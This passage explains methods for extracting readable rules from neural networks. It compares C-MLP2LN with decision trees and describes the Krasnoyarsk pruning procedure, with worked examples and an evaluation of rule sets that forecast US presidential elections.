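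Even a few rules can overfit the breast cancer data from Ljubljana. The single rule predicts that the cancer will return if it has spread to more than two lymph nodes and is of the highest grade of malignancy. Doctors would already expect this, and the rule catches only 27 of the 85 recurrences. A set of three rules from SSV correctly classified 77.6% of the patients it was derived from, but its accuracy fell to 73.5% in tenfold cross-validation, compared with 70.3% for predicting that the cancer never returns.

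The method did poorly on the liver data. It produced 49 rules, which is a lot to read, and they misdiagnosed more than a third of the 163 test patients. Unpruned decision trees were more accurate but needed about 100 rules. The most accurate method, at around 83%, produced no rules and gave each patient the diagnosis of the most similar patient on record.

### Whether a network was needed

A neural network wasn't needed to find short, accurate rules for the mushrooms. SSV also classified every record correctly with four rules, and it used five attributes instead of six. Its first two rules are the same as C-MLP2LN's, and the other two use gill size, the surface of the stalk above the ring and how the mushrooms cluster. Duch and colleagues call this perhaps the simplest set found so far. Using a network didn't guarantee short rules either. BRAINNE, which also extracts rules from networks,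 produced 300 rules with more than 8,000 conditions, and they were only 91% accurate.

The medical results were similar. On the thyroid test, CART matched C-MLP2LN and C4.5 did slightly better. On appendicitis, C-MLP2LN beat the decision trees, but PVM, a program that searches for rules directly, found almost the same two rules with the same accuracy. C-MLP2LN's rules require one blood measurement to exceed 6,650 or another to exceed 12, while PVM's thresholds are 6,600 and 11.

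C-MLP2LN beat decision trees most clearly on the second of the "Monk's problems", an artificial task with the same "exactly two of six" rule that Towell and Shavlik used. It classified every case correctly, compared with 80.6% for SSV and 67.9% for ID3, an older tree program. But it needed 16 rules and 8 exceptions, with 132 conditions in total, to express this short rule. AQ17-DCI, a rule learner that used no network, also scored 100%.

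Duch and his co-authors also preferred networks because a network can learn the ranges and the rules together, and it tends to put its thresholds well away from the data, which should make the rules more robust. They criticised decision trees as unstable, since a small change in the training data can produce quite a different tree. Their own method has a similar problem. When started from different random weights on the appendicitis data, C-MLP2LN found a second pair of rules, one of which used a different blood measurement. The second pair had an overall accuracy of 89.6%, compared with 91.5% for the first. The group regards such alternatives as useful because an expert can choose among them, but they may be less helpful to a doctor who wants to know why a patient received a diagnosis.

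Decision trees also took less work. According to the 2000 paper, C-MLP2LN is "not completely automatic", because training sometimes slows down and someone has to experiment with the settings. The SSV decision tree found its thyroid rules fully automatically, and they were 99.33% accurate on the test patients, 0.03 percentage points below the network's rules.

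## The Krasnoyarsk procedure for a logically transparent network

Alexander Gorban and his colleagues in Krasnoyarsk, Siberia, pruned a larger network until a person could read what was left, whereas C-MLP2LN grows a small one. They described the procedure in their 1999 paper, and Gorban and Mirkes gave a fuller account in *Pruning coupled with learning, ensembles of minimal neural networks* (2020, revised 2023).

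### The group and its software

Gorban (1952–2025) was a mathematician at the Krasnoyarsk computing centre of the Russian Academy of Sciences. He published the Russian book *Training Neural Networks* in 1990. In the lecture collection *Нейроинформатика* ("Neuroinformatics", 1998), by Горбань, Дунин-Барковский and colleagues, Mirkes recalls that Gorban's two reasons for pruning in that book were to make networks easier to build in hardware and to make explicit what a network has learned. Mirkes adds that LeCun, Denker and Solla described a much narrower version of the technique at the same time, calling it "optimal brain damage".

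According to *Alexander N. Gorban*, a DAMDID conference tribute to him, the group developed its methods between 1987 and 1999, and its software became widely used in Russia, particularly in medicine. Working with doctors, the group built systems to assess the risk of complications after a heart attack, diagnose acute abdominal pain and predict problems in pregnancy.

*MultiNeuron* (Gorban, Rossiyev and Dorrer, 1995) describes one of these programs. Its most striking result was to cut the number of measurements needed to forecast heart failure in patients with disturbed heart rhythms from 97 to 4. The evidence is weaker than that reduction suggests, because the group had only 70 patients and trained one network on the 20 with pacemakers and another on the remaining 50. With 97 measurements on so few people, some set of four could fit the outcomes by chance, and the talk gives no accuracy for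 new patients.

The group didn't always want rules. In the same talk, it presented networks that used 91 questionnaire answers to predict how students would rate one another as future colleagues. The networks did this without the usual step of describing each student's personality, which the group considered an advantage because it shortened the questionnaire.

### Training with a tolerance

The procedure starts with a network that already solves the task. In a 1998 chapter, Mirkes recommends using somewhat more neurons than necessary and doubling their number each time training fails. The networks were small; the group had never needed more than a few dozen neurons for problems in medical diagnosis, space navigation and psychology.

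Gorban and colleagues advise against the usual squared error as the loss, because training continues to reduce it long after the answers are good enough. They prefer a loss with a tolerance. If z is the correct answer, ŷ the network's output and ε the tolerance, one such loss is

L = 0 if |z − ŷ| ≤ ε, and (|z − ŷ| − ε)² otherwise.

With a tolerance of 0.2 and a correct answer of 1, an output of 0.9 has a loss of 0, and an output of 0.7 has a loss of 0.01. A total loss of zero means every output is within the tolerance. Many different sets of weights can achieve this, so the procedure can look for a simple one. Requiring zero loss also gives pruning a clear stopping point, when retraining can no longer achieve it.

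Pruning may require dozens of rounds of retraining, so training speed matters. The group calculated the gradient over the whole training set and used established optimisation methods to choose the size and direction of each step. It reported that training was up to 100,000 times faster than with the original form of backpropagation. In 1999, a personal computer needed a few minutes for several hundred examples with several dozen inputs.

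### Estimating the cost of a change

Before changing a weight, the program estimates how much damage the change would do. Calculating this estimate, called a sensitivity indicator, is faster than trying every possible change and measuring the loss each time.

The estimate comes from Taylor's formula, which approximates a curve near a point by a straight line with the same slope. Let Lⱼ be the loss on training example j. If one weight changes from w to v and the others stay the same, then

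Lⱼ(v) ≈ Lⱼ(w) + (∂Lⱼ/∂w)(v − w)

where ∂Lⱼ/∂w is the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. Subtracting Lⱼ(w) leaves the estimated change in the loss, and the indicator is its absolute value:

χⱼ = |(∂Lⱼ/∂w)(v − w)|

The value v is 0 when deleting a connection, and the nearest of −1, 0 and 1 when simplifying a weight. The indicator is called first-order because it uses only first derivatives, which backpropagation already calculates for training. Gorban and Mirkes sum up the approach as "What controls training should control pruning." According to Gorban' in *Neuroinformatics*, calculating all the derivatives takes two or three times as much computation as calculating the loss once, however many weights there are.

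If a weight were 0.8, the program could change it to 1, a distance of 0.2, or delete it, a distance of 0.8.

| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Largest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative of the loss | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.2 | | |
| Indicator for changing 0.8 to 1 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Indicator for changing 0.8 to 0 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Deleting this weight appears four times as harmful as rounding it. The program makes the same calculation for every weight and starts with the one with the lowest score.

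The procedure can score a weight by its largest indicator or by its average indicator, and the choice matters for rare cases. Suppose a weight matters for only one patient in 1,000, with an indicator of 0.5 for that patient and 0 for the rest. Its largest indicator is 0.5, but its average is 0.0005, so averaging would put it among the first to be deleted. Mirkes wrote in 1998 that the group usually used the largest value, while Gorban' recommends averages.

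The same formula works for inputs and whole neurons. The program multiplies the input or the neuron's output by the derivative of the loss with respect to it, which estimates the effect of replacing that signal with zero. Scoring neurons is useful because deleting connections one by one may never remove a neuron. In the worst case, every neuron ends up with a single connection and all of them still affect the answer.

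### Why the indicator can vanish

The three derivatives in the example add up to zero, as they do when training has reached a minimum. If the total slope were not zero, moving the weight slightly in one direction would reduce the loss further. An indicator based on the total slope would therefore be zero for both changes, although one is four times as large as the other. Taking absolute values before summing over the examples avoids this particular problem.

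It doesn't help when every answer is within the loss's tolerance, because the loss is then flat around the current weights and its derivative is zero for each example.

Gorban and colleagues offer two remedies. One is to calculate the derivatives at several nearby points, reached by shifting the weights slightly at random, and average them. The other is to tighten the tolerance temporarily, so that the loss is no longer zero, and average the derivatives over several training steps.

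Suppose the loss near a minimum is (w − 0.9)², so the best value for the weight is 0.9, where the slope is zero. At 0.7, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.1, the slopes are −0.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. These four slopes average zero, but their absolute values average 0.3. The indicator for deleting the weight is then 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27.

Averaging also steadies the scores. If gradient descent goes exactly to the lowest point along each direction, its next direction is at right angles to the last, so a weight can have a large derivative at one step and almost none at the next. Mirkes warns that without averaging, the outcome of pruning would depend heavily on the weights when pruning began.

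### Alternatives to first derivatives

The simplest alternative is to delete the smallest weights first. This ignores the signals that pass through the connections, and a small weight on a strong signal can matter more than a large weight on a weak one. Second-order methods are more precise because they add the next term of Taylor's formula, which describes how quickly the slope changes. At a minimum of the error, where the first term is zero, they estimate that deleting a weight increases the error by half the square of the weight times the second derivative.

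The methods can lead to deleting different weights. Let A be the weight of 0.9 from the last example and B a weight of 1.6 with a much flatter loss, 0.05(w − 1.6)².

| | A | B | Deleted first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of weight | 0.9 | 1.6 | A |
| Averaged first-order indicator | 0.27 | 0.024 | B |
| Second-order estimate | 0.81 | 0.128 | B |
| Actual rise in the loss before retraining | 0.81 | 0.128 | B |

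Choosing by size would delete the wrong weight. The first-order indicator gives the right choice, although it underestimates the increase in error from deleting either weight. The second-order estimate is exact only because these invented curves are parabolas.

The first-order indicator can also lead the program to choose the wrong weight. If the program has to change one of the two weights to 1, it will choose B, because the indicator is 0.009 for B and 0.03 for A. But changing B would raise the loss by 0.018, while changing A would raise it by only 0.01. The indicator grows in proportion to the size of the change, while the loss grows with its square, so the method tends to overestimate the effect of small changes and underestimate that of large ones.

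Second derivatives take more computation than first derivatives. A network with 1,000 weights has 1,000 first derivatives but a million second derivatives, one for each ordered pair of weights, though some methods use only the 1,000 that involve a single weight. Gorban' wonders why Western researchers use second derivatives when averaged first derivatives are faster and need less computation. Gorban and colleagues say that averaging makes the first-order indicator a good approximation to the second-order one, but they cite their experience of building expert systems rather than a direct comparison. Gorban and Mirkes concede that simply deleting small weights "surprisingly, works".

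The group also knew about training with penalties, the method behind C-MLP2LN, but objected that several penalties are hard to balance and give the user little control over what gets removed first.

### The pruning loop

In each pass of the pruning loop, the program saves the network, changes the element with the lowest indicator and retrains the rest, starting from the current weights rather than new random ones. If retraining fails, it restores the saved copy. Before choosing an element, it trains the network for a few more rounds and averages each element's indicator over them.

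An earlier version of the procedure, described in the 1998 chapter, saves time by first checking whether the altered network still answers every example correctly. If it does, the program goes to the next weight in the ranking without retraining.

Starting from the current weights was essential. Mirkes reports in that chapter that the group pruned networks to obtain eight small structures, then tried to train those structures from random weights, and every attempt failed. The small networks could do the job, but the group's training method found suitable weights only by training a larger network first and pruning it. The group would therefore have needed the large network even if it had known in advance how small the final one would be.

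Gorban and Mirkes call the result a minimal network, meaning that no remaining element can be removed without spoiling its performance, but the loop doesn't quite establish this. It stops when the lowest-ranked element proves necessary, without trying the others, and the ranking is only an estimate. A different order of deletions may also lead to a smaller network.

Removing elements one at a time is slow, so the accelerated version starts by trying to remove half of them at once. If retraining fails, the program restores the saved copy, halves the number of elements to remove and tries again with the same ranking. If retraining succeeds, it saves the network and calculates new indicators. It stops when it cannot remove even one element.

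Suppose a network has 64 connections, 10 of them indispensable, and the ranking always puts the other 54 first.

| Attempt | Connections before | Number removed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 32 | Success |
| 2 | 32 | 32 | Failure |
| 3 | 32 | 16 | Success |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | Failure |
| 5 | 16 | 8 | Failure |
| 6 | 16 | 4 | Success |
| 7 | 12 | 4 | Failure |
| 8 | 12 | 2 | Success |
| 9 | 10 | 2 | Failure |
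| 10 | 10 | 1 | Failure, stop |

This takes 10 rounds of retraining, compared with 55 if the program removes one connection at a time. Batching saves fewer rounds when the ranking is poor, because one necessary connection can make a whole batch fail.

### Pruning without the original training method

Both versions retrain the network, so it can drift from the original. Mirkes's 1998 chapter includes a variant that stays closer to the original, for someone who has a trained network and its data but doesn't know the loss function or training method.

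The variant works on one neuron at a time. For each weight, it multiplies the proposed change by the signal arriving there and takes the largest result over all the examples. If a weight of 0.3 never receives a signal stronger than 0.1, deleting it changes the neuron's sum by at most 0.03. The program then checks that the network's outputs differ from the originals by no more than a set amount. In rule-extraction terms, this tests fidelity, whereas the main procedure tests accuracy.

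Gorban and Mirkes outline another local method, which treats each neuron as a separate statistical problem of finding the fewest inputs that reproduce its weighted sum closely enough. The method needs no repeated retraining, but someone has to decide how much error each neuron may contribute. Gorban and Mirkes also doubt that it is flexible enough to produce a logically transparent network.

### From a small network to a readable one

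A minimal network can still be hard to read, because a few neurons may have kept most of the connections. Gorban and Mirkes therefore prune in a particular order when extracting rules.

The program **limits each neuron to three inputs**. It repeatedly finds the neurons with the most inputs and, among their input connections, removes the one with the lowest indicator. If three neurons have ten, ten and six inputs, it leaves the third alone until the other two are down to six.

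**Remove spare connections.** Some neurons can manage with one or two inputs, so the program returns to ordinary pruning.

The procedure sets the weights to −1, 0 or 1 late, because a fixed weight can no longer adjust to make up for other changes.

**Replace the sigmoids with step functions.** Gorban and Mirkes say that a network simplified this far can usually take the replacement.

The procedure has no fixed order of steps. The program can begin by removing unnecessary inputs to the network, and it can remove whole neurons along the way. In 1999, Gorban and colleagues listed seven operations and left the user to choose their order based on knowledge of the subject. This freedom helps an expert who wants rules of a certain form.

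Sometimes three inputs per neuron are too few. The procedure in the 1998 chapter simplifies the network layer by layer, starting with the layer closest to the inputs, and adds neurons to a layer if some of its neurons still need more than three inputs. Gorban and Mirkes likewise suggest starting again with more neurons or more layers. A readable network may therefore need more neurons than an unreadable one, because several simple neurons have to replace one complicated neuron.

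### What three inputs allow

Gorban and Mirkes call a network logically transparent if it has gone through all these steps and no neuron has more than three inputs. With yes-or-no inputs coded as 1 and −1, such a neuron can compute only a handful of rules. When its weights are all 1, they are:

| Inputs | Bias | The neuron is on if |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | the input is true |
| 2 | 0 | at least one is true |
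| 2 | −1 | both are true |
| 3 | 0 | at least two are true |
| 3 | 1 | at least one is true |

As before, a weight of −1 means "not". One obvious rule, "all three are true", is missing. A bias of −1 doesn't produce it, because two true inputs then give a sum of 0, which the step function maps to 1. The network can express this rule indirectly by using one neuron to detect whether at least one input is false, then reversing its output with a weight of −1 in the next layer.

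The group based the limit of three on its own judgement of what people can interpret, not on a test with readers. In 1998 Mirkes gave it only as an example of a requirement that someone might set. The same chapter defined a transparent network more broadly, as one that solves its task in a way people understand and can easily put into words. The later definition is easier to check, since a computer can count inputs, but it sometimes gives odd results. For example, it excludes a neuron that computes "at least two of these five", though Gorban and Mirkes found such a rule in their election data and thought an ordinary person could follow it.

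The table also depends on the inputs being yes-or-no answers. Gorban and colleagues explain that when a step-function neuron receives measurements, its rule compares a weighted sum with a threshold. With weights of 1, 1 and −1, the rule might be that temperature plus pulse minus age, each on a suitable scale, must exceed some number. The neuron meets the three-input limit, but a doctor would still have to work out what the sum means. If a neuron with such inputs keeps its sigmoid, it yields only a formula.

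### Naming the neurons

A computer can write out what each neuron does by listing every combination of its inputs, but it can't determine what the hidden neurons stand for. Gorban and colleagues thought interpreting them was the hardest part of the work, and argued that since a person has to do it anyway, it might be best to return to reading networks entirely by hand.

The procedure's terms come from medicine. The inputs are "symptoms", and the output of a neuron in the first layer is a "syndrome", which serves as a symptom for the next layer. The person reading the network knows what the inputs mean and uses that knowledge to name the first layer's syndromes. They then use those names to understand the second layer, and continue layer by layer to the final answer, the "diagnosis".

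Consider an invented network with three neurons and five yes-or-no inputs:

- The first neuron is on if a patient has at least two of fever, chills and a high white-cell count. The reader calls this "infection".
- The second is on if the patient has a tender abdomen, a rigid abdomen or both. The reader calls this "abdominal signs".
- The third is on if both of the others are. The diagnosis is "refer to a surgeon".

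The network can now be stated in one sentence: patients who have an infection and abdominal signs should be referred. Without those names, it would take six rules with three conditions each, one for each combination of a pair of symptoms from the first group and a single symptom from the second.

The names make the rules shorter, but nothing in the procedure checks them. Another reader might call the first syndrome "inflammation", which would suggest different causes and tests without changing the network's answers. A neuron may also combine three inputs that have no sensible name in common. Gorban and Mirkes admit that the names in their election example, such as "political instability", are "rather arbitrary". Towell and Shavlik's neurons had names before training began, whereas in Krasnoyarsk whoever read the network chose the names at the end.

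This leaves the slowest work to people. Faster computers can shorten the retraining, but someone who knows the subject still has to choose the pruning steps and examine and name each neuron. The group says it built dozens of expert systems this way, but its 1999 paper describes only one application in detail, a forecast of US presidential elections from 12 yes-or-no questions.

### A pruning test on handwritten digits

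Gorban and Mirkes also tested pruning on a much larger problem. They took 10,000 images, 1,000 of each digit, from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels, giving 784 inputs. They removed 55 inputs that never varied and used a network with ten neurons in its hidden layers.

They trained the network on 70% of the images and used the same images to choose which connections to remove, ranking the connections by either weight size or first-order indicators. They used another 15% to check whether each removal was acceptable and the last 15% to measure the final accuracy. This is a sounder design than judging a pruned network on the data used to prune it. However, they present the results only as a graph of accuracy against the number of connections removed, and they draw no conclusion about which ranking did better.

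The experiment was about pruning and produced no rules. Making the network readable would have required much more pruning. Ten neurons connected to all 729 remaining pixels have 7,290 connections. Limiting each neuron to three inputs would leave 30, so the network would have to recognise every digit from at most 30 pixels. Even if that worked, the reader would still have to find a name for a neuron that is on when two of three particular pixels are dark.

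## Eight rule sets for US presidential elections

The Krasnoyarsk group's election forecast is small enough to follow from the raw data to the finished rules. Its data come from *Pattern recognition applied to presidential elections in the United States, 1860-1980* (1981), in which the historian Allan Lichtman and the geophysicist Vladimir Keilis-Borok described 31 elections by yes-or-no answers to 12 questions. Most of the questions concern the party in power: how long it has governed, whether it won more than half the vote last time, whether its nomination was contested, whether its candidate is the sitting president, and how its term went. Others concern third parties and whether either candidate is charismatic or a national hero.

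Gorban and Mirkes started from a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons each and two output neurons, one for the party in power and one for the opposition. The side with the larger output is the predicted winner. Before pruning, this network has 240 connections, nearly eight for every election in the data.

Training and pruning several networks with different starting weights and pruning steps produced eight different minimal networks. Six are logically transparent. The other two are not, because each has an output neuron with five inputs and the limit is three.

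The eight networks don't all use the same questions. In 1999, Gorban and colleagues reported that four questions had remained in every run: the contest for the nomination, social unrest, economic growth and changes in national policy. In the later set, only the nomination contest and the policy changes appear in all eight networks, and growth appears in three. None of the eight uses scandal, charisma or the number of terms in office.

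### Four of the rule sets

Most of the rules combine five warning signs for the party in power: a serious contest for its nomination, a recession in the election year, no major changes in national policy, major third-party activity, and major social unrest. In the four rule sets below, the opposition wins if either condition holds; otherwise the party in power wins.

| Rule set | First condition | Second condition |
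|---|---|---|
| A1 | At least two of: contest, recession, no policy changes | At least two of: third party, contest, unrest |
| A2 | At least two of: third party, contest, no policy changes | Both low growth and unrest |
| A4 | Both a contest and no policy changes | At least two of: third party, recession, unrest |
| A5 | At least two of the five warning signs | None |

Each condition in A1, A2 and A4 is a hidden neuron that Gorban and Mirkes named. They call the first condition "inadequate governance" in both A1 and A4, although A1 requires two signs out of three and A4 requires two particular signs. A president's governance can therefore be inadequate under one rule set but not the other.

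### One imagined election

Suppose the party in power has had a serious contest for its nomination and the country is in recession, but the president has made major policy changes and there is no third party or unrest. Two of the five warning signs are then present.

| Rule set | First condition | Second condition | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Contest and recession: two of three, met | Contest only: one of three, not met | Opposition |
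| A2 | Contest only: one of three, not met | No unrest, so not met whatever the growth | Party in power |
| A4 | Contest, but policy did change: not met | Recession only: one of three, not met | Party in power |
| A5 | Contest and recession: two of five, met | None | Opposition |

Past elections can't settle the matter because, according to the answers Lichtman has since published, no election from 1860 to 2024 had both a contest and a recession but none of the other three signs.

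The choice of rule set matters to anyone acting on the rules. Gorban and Mirkes imagine a strategy game in which the opposition uses A1 to plan its campaign. A nomination contest counts towards both of A1's conditions, so they suggest putting much of the effort into stirring up or publicising conflict inside the ruling party. Under A4, that effort would be wasted unless the president had also left national policy unchanged. The rules also don't show that a contest causes a party to lose votes, since an unpopular president may attract rivals and lose the election for the same reasons.

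The eight rule sets together use eight of the questions, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations of answers. Gorban and Mirkes counted how the rule sets split on each combination.

| Division of the eight rule sets | Combinations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 113 | 44% |
| Seven against one | 47 | 18% |
| Six against two | 36 | 14% |
| Five against three | 45 | 18% |
| Four against four | 15 | 6% |

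These combinations are not equally likely in real life, so the table doesn't say how often the rules would disagree about an actual election.

The count probably comes from the networks rather than the printed rules, because at least one printed rule contains a mistake. A7 counts major policy changes and an uncontested nomination in the *opposition's* favour. Franklin Roosevelt had both in 1936 and had won more than half the vote in 1932, which is enough for A7 to predict his defeat, but he won by a landslide. Taken literally, the eight printed rule sets agree on only 38 of the 256 combinations.

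The earlier version of the work contains another slip. Mirkes gave the wrong winner for the rule that became A5, saying that the party in power wins when the warning signs are present. The same paper also gives a different reading of the network behind A2, with a third symptom in the condition about growth and unrest. Reading networks by hand is evidently error-prone as well as slow, even when the networks have only a handful of neurons and the readers invented the method.

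### A rule with five inputs

A5 comes from network (e), one of the two that fail the definition of logical transparency. It is also the easiest of the eight to remember. A single neuron can compute it:

s = 1 + contest + recession + third party + unrest − policy changes

Each term is 1 for yes and −1 for no, and the opposition wins if s is 0 or more. In the imagined election, s = 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 − 1 = 0, so the opposition just wins. Mirkes points out that one neuron is enough for this problem, so the hidden layers were not needed.

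A3, by contrast, comes from a logically transparent network. Its printed version has six statements, including a "power party potential" and an "opposition party potential" that the reader has to compare. Together they reduce to the rule that the opposition wins if there are at least two of contest, recession and unrest, or if there is a contest and no change of policy. A3's network therefore meets the definition of logical transparency even though its rules need this simplification, while the network whose rules don't need it fails the definition.

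The limit of three makes more sense for hidden neurons, which someone has to name, than for output neurons. The meaning of network (e)'s output neuron, "the opposition wins", was fixed before training, so the reader only has to count to two. Lichtman's own forecasting system, the Keys to the White House, requires more counting. It is an M-of-N rule with 13 true-or-false statements as inputs, and the party in power loses if six or more are false. Even so, journalists have explained it to the public for decades.

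### Who answers the questions

Some of the 12 questions have answers that anyone can look up. Others require judging whether a contest was "serious", unrest "major" or a candidate "charismatic". For past elections, the person judging already knows who won and could easily remember a losing president's term as more troubled than it seemed at the time.

Even the supposedly objective question about growth differs between papers. According to Flinn's (1984) summary of the 1981 paper, in *Quantative Prediction of Presidential Elections*, the original question was whether growth per head during the administration had matched the average of the previous eight years and reached at least 1% a year. Gorban and colleagues ask whether average growth over the term exceeded 2.1%. Gorban and Mirkes keep the 2.1% threshold but apply it to the election year alone. Gorban and Mirkes took their data from the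 1981 paper, so if the answers there are to the original question, A2's condition about low growth misdescribes those answers. Flinn, who was working with Keilis-Borok at the time, also remembers "lively discussions" about how to answer the questions for 1980.

A British forecast gives some idea of how much the choice of expert matters. Borisyuk, Borisyuk and colleagues (2005), in *Forecasting the 2005 General Election*, adapted the American questions and had two experts answer them for every general election since 1835. They trained one network on each expert's answers, then gave both networks the same 35 questionnaires about the coming election. The first network gave Labour a 0.91 probability of winning and the second gave it 0.71. Both correctly favoured Labour, but in a closer race a gap of that size could change the predicted winner.

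### Forecasts after 1980

Gorban and Mirkes report no accuracy for their eight rule sets, either on the 31 elections or on later ones. In a 1999 paper, Gorban and colleagues claim correct predictions for all four elections from 1984 to 1996, but give no details.

Lichtman and Keilis-Borok had tested their own method, which used no neural network, more carefully than the pruned networks were tested. They counted the answers that favoured the challenger and compared the total with the totals for past winners and losers. Flinn says they went through the elections in order, predicting each from the ones before it, and were right on all but two: they got 1908 wrong, and the method gave no answer for 1912. This is weaker than a real forecast, because they already knew most of the results when they chose the questions.

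Later elections can be used as a test, because Lichtman has answered the questions about all five warning signs for every election since 1980 as part of the Keys. Growth affects A2's answer only in 2020, the one year with major unrest, and output fell that year.

| Election | Warning signs | A1 | A2 | A4 | A5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984, 2012 | None | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| 1988, 2004 | No policy changes | Right | Right | Right | Right |
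| 1992 | Third party, recession, no policy changes | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| 1996 | Third party, no policy changes | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 2000 | No policy changes | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 2008 | Recession, no policy changes | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| 2016 | Contest, no policy changes | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| 2020 | Recession, unrest | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
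| 2024 | None | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| **Correct, of 11** | | **8** | **7** | **8** | **8** |

Someone who predicted an opposition victory every time would have been right in six of the 11 elections. Tossing a coin gives eight or more correct answers about 11% of the time. So the rules may have some predictive value, but 11 elections are too few to be sure, and certainly too few to say which rule set is best.

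The full Keys did slightly better, with nine out of 11. In 2000 Lichtman forecast a victory for Al Gore, who won the popular vote but lost the presidency, and in 2016 he forecast one for Donald Trump, who lost the popular vote but won the presidency. The 2016 forecast was wrong if the Keys predict the popular vote, and the 2000 forecast was wrong if they predict who becomes president. Lichtman's admirers often credit him with a better record, and The National's *Election predictor Allan Lichtman explains wrong prediction amid Donald Trump's seismic victory* (2024) says that before 2024 he had correctly predicted every winner since 1984. Lichtman says that in 2016 he switched from predicting the popular vote to predicting who becomes president, but The Postrider's *Allan Lichtman Says He Changed What the 13 Keys Predicted for 2016* disputes this.

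Lichtman's 2024 forecast was clearly wrong. He counted four false keys, two short of the six needed to predict defeat, and predicted that Kamala Harris would win. She lost both the popular vote and the presidency. Lichtman admitted the mistake. In FOX 5 DC's *Allan Lichtman made the wrong presidential prediction in 2024* (2024), he said that the Keys assume a "rational, pragmatic electorate" and that misinformation had undermined this assumption. That may be true, but none of the 13 keys measures misinformation, and the same explanation could excuse almost any failed forecast.

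The 2024 election is harder to explain with the pruned rules, because the party in power lost even though none of the five warning signs was present. By Lichtman's answers, none was present in ten earlier elections either, and the party in power won all ten. A rule that uses only these five signs therefore cannot get 2024 right without getting those ten wrong.

### Why so many rules fit

Gorban and Mirkes relate their eight rule sets to the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's 2001 term for very different models fitting the same data about equally well. The name comes from Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Gorban and Mirkes add that the comparison is unfair to the models, because Kurosawa's witnesses lie to make themselves look better.

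Researchers now use the term "Rashomon set" for all the models of a given kind whose loss is within a chosen margin of the lowest loss any of them achieves. Training and pruning eight networks samples a few members of such a set. For some simple kinds of model, such as small decision trees, a computer can list the whole set.

The election data are small enough to count the matching rule sets by hand. Five yes-or-no warning signs have 32 possible combinations. On Lichtman's current answers, the 31 elections up to 1980 cover only 16 of them, if 1868 counts as a Republican defence of the presidency. The data don't determine who wins in the other 16, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to complete the list, all of which match the popular-vote winner in all 31 elections.

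Most of these rules are absurd, since under them a recession can make a president win who would otherwise lose. Requiring that an extra warning sign never help the party in power still leaves 230 rules, all with perfect scores.

A1 is one of the 230, but A4 and A5 are not, at least on Lichtman's current answers. In 1960 there was a recession and no major change of policy, but none of the other signs. A2 and A4 both predict a win for Richard Nixon, who lost. In 1872 there was unrest and no major change of policy, so A5 predicts a loss for Ulysses Grant, who won comfortably. Either Lichtman has revised some answers since 1981, or these rules are wrong about some of the elections their networks trained on.

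### Many answers as an advantage

Gorban and Mirkes regard the variety as a strength. They say a method that produces only one set of rules is unreliable, and that adding restrictions until a single answer remains would be "abuse against nature". They suggest two uses for the disagreements.

One option is to combine the rule sets by majority vote. A forecast on which all eight agree deserves more confidence than one that splits them five to three. Voting works best when the rule sets' errors are independent, but these can't be, because all eight were derived from the same 31 elections. A1, A2, A4 and A5 agreed about 2000 and 2024, and all four were wrong about who became president.

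The other use is to decide where to collect more data. If A1 and A4 disagree about some combination of answers, a new case with that combination will count against one of them. This is useful in a laboratory or a hospital, where researchers can look for such cases, but they can't arrange an election with a recession and a contested nomination.

A few elections did divide the rule sets, though. In 1996, for the first time, the only signs present were a lack of major policy changes and a third party. The president's victory counted against A2 and A5. The 2008 election had the same signs as 1960 and counted against A2 and A4. The 2020 election was the first with only a recession and unrest, and it counted against A1. Gorban and Mirkes allow for this outcome, writing that new data may reduce the number of models or "falsify all of them" and force a fresh start. Because elections come only every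 four years, it took until 2020 for A1, A2, A4 and A5 each to fail on a case that divided the rule sets.

Gorban and Mirkes also predict that the number of competing explanations will grow quickly with the number of inputs. The arithmetic supports this, since each additional yes-or-no question doubles the number of possible combinations of answers. Twelve questions have 4,096 combinations, and 31 elections can cover fewer than 1% of them. Preferring short rules removes many candidates, but the number of short rules also grows as questions are added. They conclude that explainable AI, the field that tries to give people reasons for a model's answers, will be most useful on problems with a small or moderate number of inputs.

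One can partly avoid this by explaining a single decision, or a small cluster of similar ones, instead of the whole model. Gorban and Mirkes accept that fewer rules then compete for each case, but say that this doesn't solve the problem as a whole, because each case or cluster now has its own rules.

Gorban and Mirkes doubt that ordinary users could cope with such collections, except in "small and attractive low-dimensional examples". They guess that a new profession, the "XAI Engineer", will use special software to manage large sets of local and global rules. Extracting rules was supposed to let a doctor or a voter check a network's reasoning without an expert's help, but if Gorban and Mirkes are right, they will still need an expert for any problem much larger than this one.

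## Extracting rules from deep networks layer by layer

In the Krasnoyarsk approach, people interpret a network by naming the neurons in one layer and using those names to understand the next. When nobody can name the hidden neurons, the alternative is to replace each one with the rules that define it, as other decompositional methods do, until the rules contain only inputs. This takes one round of substitution per hidden layer, so a deep network needs several rounds, each of which can multiply the number of rules.

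### How substitution multiplies rules

One example is a network of 13 neurons in three layers, where each neuron is on when at least two of its three inputs are on. The first layer has nine neurons, each with three separate yes-or-no inputs, for 27 in total. These nine neurons feed three in the second layer, three to each, and those three feed the output neuron. Thirteen M-of-N rules, one per neuron, describe the network completely.

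The output neuron can be written as three ordinary if-then rules: A and B, A and C, B and C. A and B can each be on in three ways, so the rule "A and B" becomes 3 × 3 = 9 rules with four conditions each. In the next round, each of those four conditions can again hold in three ways, so each rule becomes 3⁴ = 81 rules.

| The rules refer to | Rules | Conditions per rule | Conditions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
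| Second layer | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| First layer | 27 | 4 | 108 |
| Inputs | 2,187 | 8 | 17,496 |

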